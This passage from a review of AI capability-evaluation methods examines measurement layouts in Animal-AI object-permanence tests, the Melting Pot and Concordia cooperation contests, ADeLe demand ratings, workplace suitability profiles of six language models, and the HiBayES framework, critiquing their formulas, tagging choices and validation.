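Burden and colleagues reply that this was "not an unreasonable assessment", because the cup tasks were the only object permanence tests without platforms. They are right that the results could not separate the two explanations. The wrong explanation predicted the held-out results almost perfectly, but it would probably fail to predict results on a grid task without platforms. They conclude that evaluators need layouts that include the important metafeatures and batteries that vary confounded features independently.

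This also matters for the Olympics results, because those profiles were checked only with a prediction test, and agent 23 did very well on the same kind of test.

### The fraudsters

The two fraudsters, agents 15 and 16, always went to where they had last seen the reward. In the cup and grid tasks, this leads to the right place even if the agent doesn't understand that the reward still exists. Agent 15 passed 99% of all instances and agent 16 passed 94%. Team B judged that both had object permanence, and the layout put them at the top of the scale.

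Only the chick task could expose the trick, because its lights go out before the reward veers to one side, and an agent that heads for where it last saw the reward ends up in lava. But the battery had only 36 chick instances that required object permanence, compared with 359 for the cup task and 191 for the grid task, and the trick failed on only some of the 36. These few failures, among more than 2,000 results, barely changed the estimates.

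Burden and colleagues respond that an evaluator should give the chick tasks more weight when an agent does well on everything else. That would have helped here, but the evaluator has to suspect the trick first. Adding a metafeature for whether the reward ended up where the agent had last seen it might work better, because the failures would then form a pattern instead of looking like noise.

Later work with real agents shows that relying on the chick task also has a drawback. In *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the same three kinds of test to trained agents, to 30 children aged four to seven, and to a simple program that approaches any reward it can see, avoids lava and walks around walls. The program has no memory, so it cannot have object permanence. It passed 11% of the cup tests and 4% of the grid tests,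 but 49% of the chick tests, compared with 68% for the children. An evaluator who relied heavily on the chick task would catch the fraudsters but overestimate this program. Voudouris and colleagues recommend using the tasks together because they rule out different tricks, and they included 126 chick tests instead of 36.

They did not use measurement layouts, but their results suggest that real agents would be harder to profile than Team A's. None of the trained agents showed robust object permanence, and their other abilities were uneven. One agent, trained with the Dreamer-v3 algorithm on the basic tasks and all the controls, passed 70% of the grid controls but only 18% of the basic tasks and 1% of the cup controls. Such an agent is more like Team A's context-specific agents, whose profiles Team B only partly recovered, than like agent 6, whose only problem was with lava.

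## How the method has fared on other AI systems

In the Animal-AI tests, agents acted alone in an arena where the experimenters knew every distance. Three later studies, on the Melting Pot contest, the Concordia contest and AI systems for the workplace, apply measurement layouts to groups of agents and to language models, whose tasks make demands that can't be physically measured. A fourth project, ADeLe, rates the demands of text questions but predicts success in a different way. José Hernández-Orallo co-wrote all four, Lucy Cheke co-wrote the workplace study and ADeLe, and Burden co-wrote ADeLe. These researchers know the method well and also have a stake in it, so it is to their credit that they report several comparisons in which it came second.

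### Cooperation in Melting Pot

Melting Pot is a platform for testing how AI agents behave around other agents. Each scenario combines a simulated world with pre-programmed co-players. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 26 entries to a contest with 51 held-out scenarios. The organisers had labelled each scenario with its cooperation demands, drawn from a list of 16 that included reciprocity and forgiveness.

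Because a demand here is either present or absent, the layout does not subtract it from a capability. Instead, each entry has an ability between 0 and 1 for each of the seven demands that the researchers kept, and a base chance that applies when a demand is absent. They treat the abilities as non-compensatory, so they multiply:

expected score = x₁ × x₂ × … × x₇

Each x is the entry's ability if the scenario makes that demand, and its base chance otherwise. The paper describes the base chance as the probability of success when a scenario makes no demands. But the formula multiplies by the base chance once for each absent demand, so in a scenario that makes none of the seven, a base chance of 0.85 gives an expected score of 0.85⁷, or about 0.32, rather than 0.85.

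Tešić and colleagues fitted the layout to 80% of each entry's results and used it to predict the rest. They compared it with three "assessors", models trained only to predict performance. Linear regression adds up a fixed effect for each demand. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones, and tabPFN is a neural network for small tables of data. For most entries, all four predicted results more accurately than the entry's mean score did. XGBoost and tabPFN were slightly more accurate than the layout and linear regression. For several entries, every model predicted poorly.

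Unsurprisingly, the layout did about as well as linear regression. In this layout, adding a demand multiplies the expected score by a fixed factor (the ability divided by the base chance), so the logarithm of the expected score is a weighted sum of the demands. Tešić and colleagues make the fair point that regression coefficients are not capabilities, because they change with the mix of tasks, but with demands this simple, the abilities are close to being regression coefficients themselves.

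The test was also easier than predicting behaviour in a new setting. The researchers averaged scores over blocks of five episodes and held out individual blocks rather than whole scenarios, so the held-out results came largely from scenarios also used for fitting.

### Did the low scorers cooperate better?

Some low-scoring entries had higher estimated abilities than high-scoring ones, especially in reciprocity and following conventions, while the high scorers had higher base chances. Tešić and colleagues suggest that some leading teams may have done well mainly in scenarios where cooperation helped little. This fits the organisers' report that the winner hard-coded its behaviour for particular worlds. However, a high base chance could also reflect general competence.

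But the ability estimates are easy to misread. The table compares one of Team 1's entries with Team 10's, which was among the eight lower scorers. The last two rows come from putting the published estimates into the formula.

| | Team 1 | Team 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Expected score with no demands | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Expected score when only reciprocity is needed | 0.14 | 0.13 |

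Team 10's entry has a higher reciprocity estimate than Team 1's, but Team 1's should still score slightly better in scenarios that call for reciprocity. Such scenarios cut Team 1's expected score by half and Team 10's by about a seventh. Team 10's estimate may be higher only because its expected score was already low and had little room to fall.

The way the researchers chose the demands also affects this finding. They first removed demands that duplicated others. Time pressure, partner choice and ostracism occurred in exactly the same scenarios, so the ability labelled "time pressure" could equally be an ability to choose partners. They then kept a demand only if scores were lower when it was present, reasoning that a demand should make a task harder. But scores can be higher in scenarios with a genuine demand if those scenarios happen to be easier in other ways, and dropping that demand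 leaves part of cooperation out of the profile. They also excluded the eight lower scorers when calculating these correlations, so they kept the demands that went with lower scores among the stronger entries. This selection partly produces the finding that those entries do better when the demands are absent.

Tešić and colleagues interpreted a profile only if its R² exceeded 0.25. R² is the share of variation in held-out scores that the predictions explain, and always predicting the mean gives about zero. Ignoring profiles that predict badly makes sense, but a profile can pass this threshold with almost three quarters of the variation unexplained, and in the 2023 tests even excellent predictions sometimes came from a wrong profile. The threshold also excludes the entries whose results were least related to the listed demands, so the remaining profiles are not a representative sample of the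 contest.

### Language-model agents in Concordia

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a similar contest in which agents interacted in ordinary language. Its five settings included haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between villages. All the agents ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The 25 teams wrote only the code around it, which might manage an agent's memory or work out its options. Differences between the profiles therefore reflect this code, not the model.

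Before the contest began, the organisers tagged each setting with the abilities they expected it to require, so the results could not influence the tagging. Smith and colleagues then kept only the tags that went with lower scores, so the results did influence which tags were used. They also gave the layout information about which setting each result came from and whether the agent under test was in the majority or the minority.

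The layout predicted about as well as linear regression but worse than XGBoost. For some agents, all three did worse than a baseline that always predicted the agent's mean score in the fitting data. Smith and colleagues show profiles only for agents with an R² of at least 0.35. Among these, the top agents differed from a baseline agent called the rational agent mainly in persuasion.

That may be right, but persuasion is hard to isolate with these five settings. The paper tags every setting except haggling with it, so a high persuasion estimate is hard to distinguish from relatively good performance everywhere but at haggling. Convention following is also hard to isolate because only one setting, based on a reality show, is tagged with it.

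### Language models as raters

People can tag 51 scenarios by hand, but language-model benchmarks contain thousands of questions, so ADeLe (annotated demand levels) uses a language model to rate them. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) presented the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature*. Its rubrics cover 18 kinds of cognitive and knowledge demand. Each scale starts at 0 for negligible demand and has no fixed maximum; 5+ covers anything beyond the rubric's highest example. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version covers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, for a total of 289,944 ratings.

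These ratings put very different questions on common scales without using any model's answers to judge their difficulty. Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on each scale by plotting its success rate against the level of demand and finding the level at which it succeeds half the time. The 2023 method defines a capability the same way. But ADeLe draws a separate curve for each ability from a selected subset of the questions, while a measurement layout estimates all the capabilities together.

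Microsoft researchers worked on ADeLe, and the company's *ADeLe* presents it as a way to predict performance on new tasks and trace it to particular strengths and weaknesses. The project's 2025 preprint makes these predictions with assessors, the same type of model that matched or slightly beat the measurement layouts in the two contests. Good predictions from ADeLe would therefore show that the demand ratings contain useful information, but they would not confirm the formulas in a measurement layout.

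In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) adopt the same rating procedure, in which a language model rates the difficulty of questions that are then used to judge language models. They respond to the obvious objection that this is circular by arguing that the rater and the test-taker have separate jobs. The rater only applies a rubric containing human experts' judgement, and earlier research has established that language models agree well with experts on this kind of work.

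This reply is reasonable because it is easier to recognise that a question needs a long plan than to make the plan. But they did not fully separate the raters from the tested systems in their own study, since Gemini 3 Flash was one of the two raters and also one of the six systems tested.

The other rater was GPT-4o. For the 16 capabilities that Prunty and colleagues kept, the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings ranged from 0.38 for mental simulation to 0.81 for theory of mind (reasoning about what others believe and want). They dropped two other capabilities because the correlation was close to zero. They also note that, for every capability they kept, the raters were within one level of each other on at least 74% of the questions. This is weak reassurance, because the figure was about 80% for the two capabilities they dropped, and because two models can agree by making the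 same mistakes.

### Merging capabilities and finding the weakest link

Prunty and colleagues wanted to help organisations decide which work to give to AI. They assembled 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks and used a measurement layout to profile six AI systems.

They soon found that the questions' demands overlapped. A question that requires a lot of planning often requires a lot of mental simulation too, so a failure does not show which ability was lacking. They therefore merged capabilities whose ratings rose and fell together, reducing the 16 to eight. Planning, procedural memory, mental simulation and spatial reasoning, for example, became "action planning and simulation". This avoids giving separate estimates for abilities that the questions cannot distinguish, but it means that a system that plans well and reasons badly about space gets a single estimate for both. Burden and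 colleagues had recommended tests that vary such demands independently, but that would have meant writing new questions.

The layout also needed a rule for combining the eight capabilities. For each one that a question requires, the margin is the capability minus the demand. Averaging the margins lets a strength make up for a weakness, while taking the lowest one makes the weakest capability decide the result. Soft-minimum pooling covers the range between these extremes:

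z = α − (1/τ) × ln(average of e^(−τ × margin))

The chance of success is again σ(z). The constant α shifts all the chances up or down, and τ sets how much the weakest capability dominates. The rule approaches a plain average of the margins as τ approaches zero, and the lowest margin as τ grows.

Suppose a system exceeds one demand by 3 and falls short of another by 1, and α is zero. Averaging gives a margin of 1 and a 73% chance of success. The weakest-link rule gives −1 and 27%. With τ = 1, the soft minimum gives about −0.33 and 42%. Unlike multiplying the chances of meeting each demand, the soft minimum gives the same result for seven demands with equal margins as for one.

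### Recovering abilities from simulated answers

To choose τ, Prunty and colleagues created 20 synthetic agents with known capabilities, simulated their answers and tried to recover the capabilities from those answers. With plain averaging, the correlation between true and estimated values averaged 0.79 across the eight capabilities, and the lowest was 0.61. With τ = 1, the average was 0.84 and the lowest was 0.76. With τ = 2, the average was slightly higher but the lowest fell to 0.72, so they chose τ = 1.

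This is an easier test than Team B's in 2023, because Prunty and colleagues used the same formulas to generate the answers and to interpret them. They acknowledge that the test shows only that the abilities can be recovered if the formulas are correct. They leave it to future work to test whether real systems follow the soft-minimum rule. The value of τ that makes abilities easiest to estimate may not be the one that best describes how real systems fail.

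The simulations also revealed a problem with the scale. Raising every capability by one unit and lowering α by one leaves the predictions unchanged. The correlation between true and estimated overall levels was only 0.12 when each agent had its own α, but 0.98 when all the agents shared one. Prunty and colleagues therefore used a shared α for the real systems, so adding or removing a system may shift the levels of the others. They warn against comparing levels from separately fitted groups.

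In this respect, the workplace version resembles the Epoch Capabilities Index more than it does the original method. The pattern of strengths and weaknesses within a profile is less affected, and the correlation is 0.92 under either arrangement.

### Six profiles

The table gives each system's share of correct answers and its estimated level on five of the eight capabilities. One unit equals one level of demand.

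| System | Correct | Semantic memory | Language | Integration and control | Planning and simulation | Object permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.3% | 6.25 | 5.03 | 4.90 | 4.25 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.4% | 6.12 | 4.96 | 5.06 | 2.37 | 0.11 |
| o4-mini | 61.8% | 6.34 | 2.90 | 2.92 | 1.63 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5-nano | 56.0% | 6.17 | 2.22 | 4.19 | 1.34 | −0.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.7% | 5.73 | 4.93 | 2.21 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
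| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8% | 2.95 | 4.07 | 2.91 | 2.31 | 1.58 |

Prunty and colleagues conclude that the systems are strongest in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning and in reasoning about objects and actions. The two Gemini 3 models stand out mainly for planning and integrating information. This profile is plausible and more informative than the share of correct answers.

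Some of the individual estimates are harder to believe. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the fewest questions correctly but has by far the highest estimate for object permanence. Its estimated semantic memory (memory for facts) is almost three levels below that of any other system. Perhaps the layout leads the method to attribute Gemini's failures to poor memory and similar failures in the other five systems to poor object permanence.

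The recovery test gives little reassurance about the estimates for real systems, because 18 of those 48 estimates fall outside the range of the synthetic agents' abilities (1.08 to 4.60). The 18 include five of the six estimates for semantic memory and five of the six for object permanence.

To connect the profiles to jobs, the researchers asked 410 workers which capabilities mattered most in their main activities. They then averaged each system's capabilities, weighted by importance. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash came second. The same two models also had the highest shares of correct answers, so the profiles would have added little for an organisation that only wanted to pick the best of the six. The order changed somewhat further down, with GPT-4o-mini rising to third for building rapport.

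Prunty and colleagues also caution that the workers rated how important each capability is, not how much of it a task demands. The suitability scores can therefore rank systems for an activity but cannot predict how often a system will succeed at it.

### A Bayesian method with a different aim

HiBayES, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, also applies Bayesian models to evaluation results, but mainly to measure the uncertainty in scores. Its hierarchical models can group repeated attempts by task and tasks by subject, so that estimates for a group with few results draw on the results of similar groups. This is useful when a test is too expensive to run many times.

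HiBayES does not require a theory of what each task demands, so it avoids many of the disputes over tags, rubrics and linking functions. It can help show whether a gap between two models is larger than chance would explain, but an evaluator would still need information about the tasks' demands to find out which missing capability caused the gap.
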